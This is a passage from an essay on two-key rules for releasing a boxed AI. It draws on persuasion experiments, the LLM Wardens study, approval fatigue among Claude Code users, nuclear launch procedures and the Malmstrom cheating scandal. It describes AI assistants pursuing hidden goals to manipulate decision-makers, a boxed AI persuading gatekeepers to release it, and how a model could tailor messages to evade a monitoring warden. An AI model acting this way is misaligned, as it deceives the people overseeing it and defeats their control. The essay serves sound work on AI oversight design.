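Choosing two keyholders from different backgrounds might not help much either. The AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups. The lead was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

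The effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. This gives some support to a compulsory delay before release, but it doesn't show how long the delay should be, because the researchers took no measurements between the conversation and the later survey. The AI had also stopped talking to these people, whereas a boxed AI would keep talking to its gatekeeper during the delay unless someone cut off the conversation.

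### From a changed opinion to a release

Whether a shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale would lead to a wrongful release depends on where the gatekeeper starts and how much certainty the organisation demands. Suppose she approves a release once her confidence that it is safe passes 50. A 13-point shift would be enough if she started at 40, but not if she started at 10. Neither experiment measured these things for a release decision, so the shift can't be read as a 13% chance of wrongful release. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% with the various groups of human persuaders. This shows that the AI can move many people past a threshold, although the threshold here was the midpoint of an opinion scale.

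The volunteers also differed from gatekeepers in ways that made them easier to persuade. They had no training and no duty to refuse, and they lost at most some quiz money or a pound. A gatekeeper would know that she was talking to an AI and why she should distrust it. That knowledge may help less than expected, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, although a label is much weaker than a warning that this system may be trying to escape.

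Other differences favour the AI. Each conversation in the experiments lasted minutes, but a gatekeeper might talk to the same system every day for months. She may also depend on it for her work, and in time know it better than she knows some of her colleagues. The experiments make it more plausible that a model could persuade some gatekeepers, but they don't give a value for p, the chance that a keyholder wrongly approves.

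### A warden that reads along

One experiment, reported in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), comes close to testing a second watcher. In it, 120 people each made four decisions while chatting with an AI assistant: whom to hire, how much computer access to give a programming assistant, which business plan to present, and where to invest. The assistant was honest in two of the decisions and had a hidden goal that went against the participant's interests in the other two.

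Some participants also had a warden, a second language model that read the whole conversation but not the assistant's private reasoning. After each of the assistant's messages, the warden could send the participant a private warning. It could not block or change the assistant's messages, and the participant made the decision.

Assistants with a hidden goal got their way 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it. The rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for access to the computer, 38 for the business plan and 19 for the hiring decision. The drop for the hiring decision was too small to be statistically significant in a study of this size.

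The warden also made participants miss some good advice. When the assistant was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often. The drop was largest in hiring and investment, where the warden sometimes treated an honest comparison of the options as an attempt to steer. In decisions about access to the computer, the harm was often smaller than the figure would imply, because people who refused to open a whole folder usually offered the particular files or text that the assistant needed. That is a sensible response to many requests for release.

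Whether 8.6 points is a high price depends on the stakes, as it does with wrongful refusals under a two-key rule. If a bad decision does as much harm as a good one does good, the warden is worth having once about a fifth of the assistants have a hidden goal. If a bad decision does a thousand times as much harm, it is worth having once about one assistant in 4,000 does. (These figures assume that the experiment's averages carry over.)

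If a second keyholder, just as easy to steer but fully independent of the first, had also needed to agree, the assistants would have succeeded 0.654², or 42.8%, of the time. The warden lowered their success rate further than that, although it had no power to decide, because it improved the judgement of the person deciding. If two independent people had each received a warden's warnings, both would have given way only about 9% of the time. An organisation with two poorly informed keyholders may therefore gain more by informing them better than by adding a third.

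But a warden that only advises still leaves a lone gatekeeper, and nearly a third of the participants still gave in. The organisation could instead forbid any release the warden flags. The warden would then hold a second key, but each false alarm would block a release, and the person could no longer overrule it.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations in which language models played every part, including the person making the decision. Two of the 14 scenarios closely resemble the gatekeeper's problem. In one, a boxed AI asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. In the other, a lead researcher presses a safety reviewer to approve a model despite three unresolved problems found in testing. In the main comparison, across all 14 scenarios, the warden cut the success rate of hidden goals from 34.7% to 12.3% and lowered that of honest agents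 by 14.8 percentage points. But the simulated decision-makers followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did. The researchers regard the simulations as a way to compare wardens, not to estimate how people would behave.

### Would two models make the same mistakes?

In the experiment with people, the assistant was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model from the same family. The warden more than halved the assistant's success, so it was effective despite being weaker and closely related to the assistant. In the simulations, assistants achieved their hidden goals 13.5% of the time with a weak warden and 10.8% of the time with one as strong as the assistant.

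These averages don't show whether models tend to miss the same things, but there are good reasons to suspect that they do. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same factual errors or miss the same flaw in an argument. If training gave one model a hidden goal, a closely related model might have acquired the same goal and therefore not warn anyone. In the experiment, the researchers gave the goal only to the assistant, through instructions. A real AI with information about the warden could also tailor its messages to both the human and the warden.

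But a model does not get tired or worry about its career, and this warden was not the one that had to be persuaded. A person and a model therefore probably share fewer errors than two models do. This is a reason to add wardens alongside human keyholders rather than replace one of them with a second model.

Researchers could measure the overlap directly by giving the same conversations to wardens from several companies and counting how often two of them miss the same manipulation. If each misses 20% of the cases, both will miss 4% if their errors are independent and 12% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

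The human keyholders may also be less independent than they look. In half of its attempts to mislead a participant, the assistant received a profile of that person, with personality scores and answers about programming, investing and chatbots. The profiles made no significant difference to its success, either with people or in the simulations. If models gain little from tailoring their arguments to the individual, an argument that persuades one keyholder is more likely to persuade the other. The evidence for this is thin, because the estimated effects of the profiles ranged from 19 points worse to 20 points better across the four decisions, and a short questionnaire contains far less than an AI could learn about a gatekeeper in months of conversation.

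### When people stop reading

A gatekeeper can approve something dangerous without being persuaded, because she has stopped paying attention. The best evidence comes from AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was designed to ask its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve after many requests.

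Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission requests. Anthropic notes that most of these requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. The blog Hyrax reports that in a more informative test, Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic filter stopped 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. Anthropic was making the case for letting the filter replace manual approval, so an independent team should repeat the test.

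If the figures are roughly right, a second key can't make up for lost attention. Suppose every command needs approval from two tired reviewers, each of whom stops 5% of dangerous commands. If their errors are independent, together they stop 9.75%, which is fewer than one fresh reviewer stops alone. Real pairs would probably do worse, because a long session tires both reviewers.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. The blog attributes the difference to users reading the plans but approving individual requests without reading them. Some of the difference may instead come from users rejecting safe plans because they want something else.

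Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why supervising an agent is demanding. The user has to follow the agent's plan, remember what it has done, and judge each step as an expert would, all while doing her own work. The agent also produces material faster than she can review it. The researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 think people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and they would relax the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. Relaxing them for a boxed AI would itself be a release, so both keyholders should have to agree to it.

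Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let an AI do the work get less practice at it, and so lose the ability to spot mistakes. Developers can make this worse by training a system on its users' approvals, since a tired user rewards whatever is easy to approve. The paper is a review and an argument with no new experiment, and part of its evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own experience. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions. This seems right for someone who approves hundreds of commands a day. It is less clear for a keyholder who decides on a few releases a year, for whom lack of practice may be a bigger danger than fatigue.

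Several of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues list would suit a pair of keyholders. Each could record her decision before seeing the AI's recommendation or her colleague's decision. The organisation could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. They also suggest that an additional person review actions with serious consequences. They report no test of how well these measures work together.

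It also proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This could supply the numbers missing from the arithmetic of the two-key rule. The organisation would mix unsafe requests in with the real ones and cancel any that both keyholders approved. Each keyholder's misses would give an estimate of p, and the requests both missed would give an estimate of the correlation r. Because two fairly careful keyholders would seldom miss the same request, estimating r might take 100 planted requests or more. That many extra decisions would make it hard for keyholders to stay attentive, so the test would have to be spread over a long period or run on keyholders in training.

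## Missile launch crews: two officers, two keys

The two-key rule is named after and modelled on the launch system of the Minuteman, the American land-based nuclear missile. Since the early 1960s, pairs of Air Force officers, called missileers, have waited in underground launch centres for an order to fire. Unlike the volunteers in the persuasion experiments, they train constantly for a single task, and their equipment prevents either officer from doing it alone.

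### From the order to the launch

The clearest official accounts describe older versions of the missile. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* follows the crew of Delta One, a launch centre that is now part of a historic site. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* gives much the same launch sequence for the Minuteman II.

1. An alarm sounds, and a coded order to launch comes over the loudspeakers. Only the president can authorise it.
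2. The officers compare the code in the order with a sealed authenticator, an envelope containing the code that a genuine order must match. It lies in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. Both must agree that the order is genuine.
3. Each officer inserts a launch key into a console. They strap themselves into their chairs in case a nuclear strike hits the site.
4. The commander reads out the codes character by character, and the deputy checks and repeats each one.
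5. They turn their keys at the same moment. The switches are 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both.
6. The two keys together produce one launch vote. The missiles need a second vote, either from another launch centre, where two more officers follow the same steps, or from an airborne command post.

When the second launch vote comes from the ground, four people have turned four keys. At Delta One, ten missiles would have left their silos within five minutes.

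*The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, describes how today's Minuteman III is launched. A code first enables the missile, a step one officer compares to cocking a pistol. The two officers in a crew must then turn a key and three other switches simultaneously to cast the crew's vote, and a launch requires votes from two crews.

Another launch centre can try to inhibit an authorised launch, but according to Wiese, several centres together can override that centre. Crews can also set the missiles to accept radio commands from an aircraft, which could then launch them even if an enemy had compromised every missileer in the complex.

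The Air Force designed the system this way to prevent both a launch that the president didn't order and a failure to carry out one that the president did. Suppose that five centres can vote, and that each independently has a 1% chance of voting for a launch that nobody ordered and a 1% chance of failing to vote for an ordered one. If a launch needed the votes of two particular centres, the risk of a wrongful launch would be 0.01%, and the risk that an ordered launch failed would be 2%. If any two of the five are enough, the risk of a wrongful launch rises to about 0.1%, but the risk that an ordered launch fails drops to about one in 20 million. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the other centres' attempts to inhibit a wrongful launch, but they show why a force that must be able to launch would not give every crew a veto.

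If a keyholder refuses to release a boxed AI, the developer usually loses only time, so there is much less reason than with a missile launch to let other keyholders override the refusal.

The submarine procedure adds a safeguard against a whole crew launching without orders. The captain and the executive officer, who is second in command, must both agree that the order is valid, and the weapons officer must also confirm the launch. Some of the keys are locked in safes on board, and nobody on the submarine has the combinations until they arrive with the launch order. Officers who agreed among themselves to launch would therefore still need the combinations from a higher authority. An AI company could copy this by giving an outside body part of what is needed to release the AI, so that its own staff could not release it just by agreeing to.

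### What the second person must be able to do

The keys matter only during a launch, but people also maintain the missiles, carry parts and handle codes. For this daily work the U.S. Air Force (2020) relies on the two-person concept, which is meant to minimise and detect opportunities for a lone individual to perform "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Its earlier rules, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), had the more ambitious goal of ensuring that a lone individual could not do so.

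Each member of a two-person team must be certified as reliable, know the task's safety and security requirements, have completed the training, and be assigned to the task. Each must also be able to detect a wrong step promptly. Anyone who sees one must act immediately to stop it and report it to a supervisor.

A second person's presence alone doesn't meet these requirements. Someone who doesn't know which cable a technician should disconnect may not notice when he disconnects the wrong one. The Air Force therefore doesn't count unqualified visitors as team members. They may enter a restricted area for a particular job only if a qualified two-person team escorts them. Two people who hold only interim certificates can't form a team, and a guard who controls the entrance can't form one with someone inside.

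The Air Force treats it as a violation if a lone individual had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if he did nothing. Briefly losing sight of a colleague is not a violation if he had no such opportunity. NIST's definition of dual authorisation, which also requires each person to be able to detect errors, leaves out this useful feature. An AI company could adopt it by recording every occasion on which one person had the means to release a system alone. It would then learn about weaknesses in its rule before anyone exploited them.

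Having two officers in the launch centre isn't enough, because one of them may be asleep. Missileers take turns to rest, and according to a Defense Department article on one crew's shift, at least one of the two is always awake. The website Nuclear Companion traces this arrangement to the 1970s, when the Air Force cut the number of missileers by a third and let one member of each crew sleep in the launch centre. The Air Force then had to modify the equipment to prevent even a remote possibility that one officer could launch alone. A sleeping officer can't notice what the other is doing, so the equipment has to provide some of the protection that a second waking officer would.

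The U.S. Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019) sets up a standing programme to look for weaknesses the service may not have found yet.

### Screening for reliability, and for obedience

The certificate of reliability comes from a personnel programme whose monitors check that people with access to nuclear weapons are mentally, physically and personally fit for the work. Wiese reports that the programme is meant to remove people who are more likely to launch without an order or less likely to turn their keys when ordered.

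An AI company would also want to screen out corrupt or unstable keyholders, who are dangerous anywhere. But screening out people who might hesitate would be harmful, because a gatekeeper's main duty is to refuse when in doubt. A company could make this mistake even without a formal programme, by giving the keys to people known for getting products out on time, since that also selects for people who are willing to go ahead.

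Screening also has limits as a defence against misuse. In an interview with the Stanford News Service (2017), the political scientist Scott Sagan said that betrayals by insiders are rare but highly damaging, and that the threat exists throughout critical national security organisations. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns that organisations with carefully screened staff can come to believe that only other organisations have traitors. It gives the example of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, who kept Sikh bodyguards after ordering a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in June 1984. Two of the guards shot her dead that October. The case shows how one event can turn two trusted people at once, though it was not a failure of a two-key rule, since either guard could have killed her alone.

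### An order to check, or a decision to judge

The missileers' keys protect against a launch without an order, but not against a bad order, because the crew only checks that the order is authentic. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

Two people are well suited to checking whether a launch order is authentic, because the code either matches or doesn't, and the second reader is likely to catch the first one's misreading. But if the president gives a genuine order by mistake, the codes will match at every launch centre. The keyholders' failures are then perfectly correlated, so requiring four keys gives no more protection than requiring one.

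Someone deciding whether to release an AI has to judge the merits, without the sealed codes a launch crew uses to check an order. She must decide whether the tests were good enough, whether the system behaved differently because it detected them, and what it could do with the access requested. Two competent people can disagree about any of these questions. If the keyholders only confirm that the paperwork is complete, the person who prepared it in practice decides alone.

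An authenticity check would still be a useful part of the decision, because the test results may no longer apply if someone changes the system after the tests. Each keyholder could compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the files awaiting release with that of the files the testers used. This is the part of the job most like a missileer's, and it would take minutes, much less time than judging the merits of the release.

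A missile also can't argue with its crew. It reports its condition, but it can't explain why last week's refusal was a mistake, offer a cure for someone's illness, or befriend them over months of night shifts. The launch order comes in a fixed format with no room for argument. Codes protect against orders forged by an enemy, but they wouldn't protect against a boxed AI that gives honest-sounding reasons to people with the authority to act on them.

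The missile system suggests some ways to limit persuasion. A company could require release requests to use a short form with fixed fields, written by someone who had not talked to the AI. It could also put the second keyholder somewhere else, as the Minuteman system does with its second crew. That crew receives the order itself and doesn't rely on the first crew's account, and if an officer pressures his partner into turning a key, their crew still has only one vote.

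### A clean record and a cheating ring

According to the Defense Department, nobody has ever ordered a missileer to launch a nuclear-armed Minuteman III at an adversary, so crews have followed the full procedure only in drills and tests. There are no known unauthorised launches either. That is reassuring, but it's weaker evidence for the two-key rule than it seems. Even if unauthorised launches happened once every 20 years on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 60 years. Nobody knows how many officers would have tried if they had been alone, or how much of the record is due to the screening, the codes or the officers' own good sense.

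A cheating scandal at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana was a narrower test of whether missileers would report each other's wrongdoing. Investigators looking into alleged drug offences searched the phones of three of the base's missileers and found material from their monthly proficiency tests. By 27 March 2014, the case had grown to 100 officers at a base with roughly 200 missileers, according to the transcript of a press briefing that day (Defense Department, 2014). A review of 88 of the cases substantiated 79 and cleared nine. The 79 included officers who had sent, received or asked for test material, and some who knew about the cheating but didn't report it.

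Four officers were at the centre of the ring, and the evidence suggested that the cheating ran from November 2011 to November 2013. Officers took three tests a month and needed 90% to pass. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who had ordered the inquiry, said none of them needed the answers to pass. But their commanders expected 100%, and some promotions depended on test scores alone. The Air Force removed nine of the base's leaders for poor oversight, and the wing commander resigned. CBS News' *Air Force fires 9 commanders in nuke missile cheating scandal* reported that officials called the dismissals unprecedented in the history of the missile force.

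The cheating at Malmstrom weakens the argument that a corrupt keyholder's colleagues may report him. Dozens of people there had something to report. If each of the 79 had independently had even a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been under 2%. Their decisions were almost certainly not independent, because they faced the same pressure for perfect scores, and anyone who had used the answers would have had to expose himself to report the cheating. The Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, said that things could have been very different "if one person had spoken up". Wilson said, however, that the cheating never endangered the nuclear force. It didn't defeat the launch keys, and someone who helps a friend cheat in an exam might well report a friend who planned to fire a missile.

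If the base had paired its missileers at random, both officers would have been among the 79 in about 15% of crews, and all four officers would have been among them in about 2% of pairs of crews. But cheating spreads through friendships and squadrons, so the true figures could have been much higher. Adding keyholders from the same group gives little protection against a lapse that the group shares.

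The cheating ring was discovered only when investigators from outside the missile force were pursuing a different offence. Wilson asked crew members at the other missile bases whether they knew of any cheating, and none said they did. When reporters at the briefing pointed out that investigators had not examined phones at those bases in the same way, Wilson replied that no evidence led there. It is hard to put much weight on the crew members' answers, since missileers at Malmstrom had been concealing their cheating for two years.

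The affair also points to a problem with testing keyholders by planting unsafe requests. If their careers depend on a perfect score, they have a reason to warn each other about the planted requests, and the company will see excellent scores without learning how careful its keyholders are. The Air Force responded to the scandal by recording only whether a missileer had passed. A company could likewise use planted requests to estimate how often its keyholders err, and act on an individual's results only when they are very poor.

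### When more guards mean less security

Seven years before the cheating began, Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding people to a security system can make it less secure. He was writing about proposals to put more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks, but his three reasons apply to any system that relies on several people, including launch crews.

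The first is common-mode error, in which a single cause makes several safeguards fail. The more guards a site employs, the more likely it is that one of them works for the attackers. This danger is greater with guards than with keyholders, because a treacherous guard can do damage alone.

Sagan's second reason is social shirking: people make less effort when they expect others to cover for them. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a Harvard researcher's reply in the same journal, restates Sagan's example in numbers. In its example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards each is 0% effective. Bunn then assumes instead that each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if their successes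 are independent.

| Guards | 15 points lost per added guard | Multiplied by 0.85 | Multiplied by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard improves security in every column, including Sagan's. His example gives a reason not to add a fourth or fifth guard, but little reason to go back to one. The second guard would add nothing only if his presence cut each guard's effectiveness from 75% to 50%.

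A keyholder who does nothing keeps the AI in its box, unlike a guard, whose inaction lets the attacker in. The danger is a keyholder who shirks by approving requests without reading them, so a company should make approval take some work. It could require each keyholder to separately write down the strongest reason to refuse and why it doesn't apply.

The third reason is overcompensation, which means that people take bigger risks because they feel protected. A company with a two-key rule might build more dangerous systems, or ask for releases it would once have thought reckless. In the earlier example, a second key cuts the risk per bad request from 10% to 5.5%. If the company then makes about 1.8 times as many bad requests, the benefit is gone, even though each pair of keyholders is doing as well as before. An audit of the keyholders alone would not reveal this, so someone also has to check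 the requests themselves.

Sagan offered no measurements of how strong these effects are, and Bunn points out that no public data existed. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as guards were added, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how common the problem is at real sites.

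Bunn agrees with Sagan that guards affect each other's performance, and adds to the case against hiring more of them. A site that expands its force in a hurry may overwork the guards it has or check new recruits less thoroughly. An AI company with only a few qualified people could make the same mistakes when choosing a second keyholder.

But Bunn also argues that adding people can make each person more effective. Guards at some American nuclear power plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues to have a chance of winning, they would be more likely to stay and fight. Similarly, a keyholder whose employer wants a release may find it easier to refuse when someone else might refuse too. More staff also make a two-person rule possible, and Bunn notes that the guards of Russia's nuclear weapons work under a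 three-person rule.

He proposes settling the matter with data from mock attacks, in which guards at nuclear sites defend against intruders armed with something like laser-tag weapons. The main difficulty is that the guards know when they are being tested, so they are unlikely to shirk then. Planted release requests would avoid this problem if the keyholders couldn't tell them from real ones.

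## Authority above the crew: one president, and keys shared by two governments

Two-person rules cover almost all work with American nuclear weapons, but they don't apply to the president, who alone may order a launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can ask military leaders for advice but doesn't need their agreement or that of Congress, and neither can overrule him. The launch crews who turn the keys are therefore carrying out one person's decision.

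### How the president came to decide alone

The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began as a restriction on the generals. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the July 1945 order that led to the bombing of Hiroshima. The order also directed the air commander to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. After the bombing of Nagasaki, the military planned to use a third bomb on 19 August. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) reports that when President Truman learned of this, he told military leaders not to use another without his explicit approval. In 1948 the National Security Council made it policy that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

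Truman's order required the president's approval but did not rule out requiring someone else's as well. Fear of a surprise Soviet attack did more than the order to make the president's approval sufficient on its own, because a second approval takes time. *The President and Nuclear Weapons* (Moniz and Nunn, 2019) describes how launch procedures came to emphasise speed during the Cold War.

### From consultation to order

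Planners designed the process for a president who learns of an incoming attack. The Congressional Research Service and Knight-Boyle describe it similarly.

1. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and officers at the warning centres judge how likely it is that the attack is real. They alert more and more senior people, and finally the president.
2. The president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders. Some of them may be unreachable, and he is free to ignore the rest.
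3. He can choose a strike from a book of prepared plans, ask for a new plan if there is time, or wait. A military aide carries the book in a briefcase that never leaves the president's side.
4. He proves his identity with a code printed on a card.
5. The Pentagon's command centre turns his order into a coded message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. Land-based missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive it. Nobody can recall them.

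A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. He would have no such deadline if he ordered a strike without being attacked, but he would send the order through the same command centre and nobody else would need to approve it.

### What subordinates may refuse

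Military law requires officers to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. An officer who misjudges which kind he has received risks up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once commanded America's nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called without warning to order a strike, he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and vital interests were at stake. He would have said he needed more information before he refused. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects questions about legality to lead to a changed order more often than a refusal.

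This check depends on a few senior officers. Once the coded message goes out, the crews don't know why the president ordered the strike or whether an attack is under way, so they can't judge whether the order is lawful. Knight-Boyle notes that the launch could go ahead even if six of the ten officers in a missile squadron refused, because only two of its five crews need to vote to launch. That is true if the six make up three whole crews. If four officers in four different crews refused, only one vote would remain, although an airborne command post could still launch the missiles.

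Law is also a weak restraint on a bad decision in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official, thinks a president could hardly start a nuclear war on a whim, but sees little protection against one who becomes erratic during a war. In his example, a strike that killed seven million Russian civilians could be lawful if it saved 170 million Americans. The president would have to show that the strike would save those Americans, but he would be making that case to his own officers, under time pressure.

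Senior officials have twice tried to add an informal check. In 1974, when President Nixon was drinking heavily and facing impeachment, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to bring any emergency order from the president to him or to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. After the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers in the command system to call him if President Trump gave a nuclear order. According to Knight-Boyle, neither instruction bound the officers who received it. Milley later told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command.

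### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, Air Force Major Harold Hering, who had won the Distinguished Flying Cross in Vietnam, was training to join a Minuteman crew when he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. When he got no satisfactory answer, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force discharged him in 1975 for poor leadership. At the inquiry, the Air Force argued that an officer who turns the key doesn't need to know whether the order is lawful, and Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being.

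General Russell Dougherty later said that Hering had made his obedience depend on his own judgement of the order. Hering insisted that he had always been prepared to follow orders and had only wanted to know what checks existed on the president.

The Air Force had a reason not to let each crew judge the president's sanity: a crew underground has almost no evidence about it, and hundreds of private judgements would make it uncertain that even a justified order would be carried out. But that doesn't answer Hering's question. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, accepts that the officer in the silo shouldn't judge, then asks who should. He argues that if people think the system is safe because somebody would stop a mad order, they should make that person's veto official. An AI company whose chief executive alone decides on releases puts its engineers in a position like Hering's, unless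 it gives them someone with the authority to take their doubts seriously.

### The case for sole authority, and for a second key

Speed is the most familiar argument for sole authority, but it applies only to retaliation, not to a first strike, which the president can spend days planning. If incoming missiles are about to destroy the weapons needed to retaliate, finding a second official could use up the time available. Even under attack, though, the president may be able to wait. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that enough American weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate, so a president can absorb an attack and decide afterwards, though with terrible losses if the warning was real.

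Defenders also appeal to civilian control. Truman feared that the generals would be too ready to use the bomb, and Wellerstein finds that presidents restrained more warlike military advisers several times during the Cold War. But two civilians could provide that control as well as one could. Wellerstein adds that the existing system compromises civilian control, since only military officers could stop a president's bad launch order.

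The argument from deterrence is harder to dismiss. An enemy who knows that two people must approve retaliation might hope that they would disagree, or try to kill one of them. Wellerstein suggests that authority could revert to one person in circumstances defined beforehand. That solves the problem for retaliation, but a president who wanted to avoid the second keyholder could then claim that those circumstances had arisen.

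A second key could guard against a president who panics in a crisis, believes a false warning or listens to reckless advisers, as well as one who goes mad. A nuclear first strike that a well-informed second official opposes would very probably do more harm than good, so Sah and Stiglitz's condition favours requiring a second key for a first strike. The case is less clear for retaliation, because an enemy who expects hesitation may be more willing to attack.

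### Proposals to add a second approval

Betts and Waxman proposed in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017) that two cabinet members certify any order for first use, and developed the plan in *The President and the Bomb* (2018). Two bills now before Congress would also restrict first use: the *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, from Representative Scott Peters, and the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu. Wellerstein describes a plan by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter of the Union of Concerned Scientists that would also cover retaliation.

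| Proposal | What it adds to the president's order | When the president could act without it |
|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | The defense secretary certifies that the order is genuine, and the attorney general that it is legal | Under enemy attack |
| Peters bill | The defense secretary certifies to congressional leaders that the decision is valid and legal | In a declared war, after a nuclear attack on the US or certain allies, or on warning of an incoming missile |
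| Markey–Lieu bill | Congress declares war and expressly authorises the strike | After a confirmed nuclear strike on the US, its territories or allies |
| Gronlund, Wright and Fetter | The next two people in line for the presidency consent, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House | When they can't be reached in a reasonable time |

Betts and Waxman want to strengthen the president's control as well as limit it. Their certificates would stop an order forged by a hacker or by the aide with the briefcase. The certificates would also reassure officers who might otherwise doubt a justified order and refuse it. An officer would have legal support for refusing an order that lacked them.

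But the two certificates cover only part of what a second keyholder should judge. The defense secretary would confirm who gave the order, much as a launch crew does, and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal, but neither would have to think it wise. The president also chooses both officials and can dismiss them. The plan would protect the country quite well against forgery and haste, but much less well against a determined president who had chosen his cabinet for loyalty.

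The Peters bill has the same weakness, and the congressional leaders who receive the certificate would have no power to stop the strike. Its exemption for incoming missiles is also broad, because it applies once warning systems have detected a launch. That would include many false alarms, when a second opinion could be especially valuable.

Congress would be a more independent keyholder because the president can't dismiss its members, but it would also be very slow. Wellerstein doubts that the sponsors of bills that would give it this role expect Congress ever to authorise a first strike, and he warns that even asking for a vote could set off a crisis. He also notes that members of Congress have often been more warlike than the president. Knight-Boyle raises the problem that the president might think a nuclear strike necessary in a war already under way.

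All these plans face constitutional objections. The president is commander in chief, and Knight-Boyle thinks it undemocratic to give unelected officials what amounts to a veto over him. Supporters answer that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. The two bills use Congress's control of spending to forbid federal money for a first strike that doesn't meet their conditions. *Can Congress Limit the President's Power to Launch Nuclear Weapons?* (2017) notes that courts have been reluctant to settle such disputes between Congress and the president. A new law might therefore go untested until someone relied on it.

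The bills have made little progress. The Markey–Lieu bill went to two House committees on 23 January 2025, the day it was introduced, and no later action is on record. Dumbacher reports that few members have signed on to such bills, although 61% of Americans in a recent poll were uncomfortable with sole authority.

The war with Iran renewed the argument over the president's sole authority in 2026. On 7 April Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports a former CIA officer's claim from the same month that a general had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes. The White House called the story false, and no evidence has confirmed it. *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, urged Congress to require presidents to consult its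 leaders before using nuclear weapons first. Consultation could slow a president down, but he could still go ahead if every leader objected. Meanwhile, the official Elbridge Colby said the Pentagon was increasing the nuclear options available to the president, in testimony published in Klippenstein's *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026).

Other countries may already require more than one top official to approve a nuclear launch, though secrecy makes this hard to confirm. Wellerstein describes a Russian system in which the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a vote, and a launch is believed to need at least two votes. In Israel, the prime minister and the defence minister reportedly must agree, and if one person holds both jobs, another minister takes the second role. China reportedly requires the heads of two committees to agree, but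 the same man heads both. A company could easily copy the Israeli precaution by barring anyone from holding two keys through two job titles.

### Keys held by two governments

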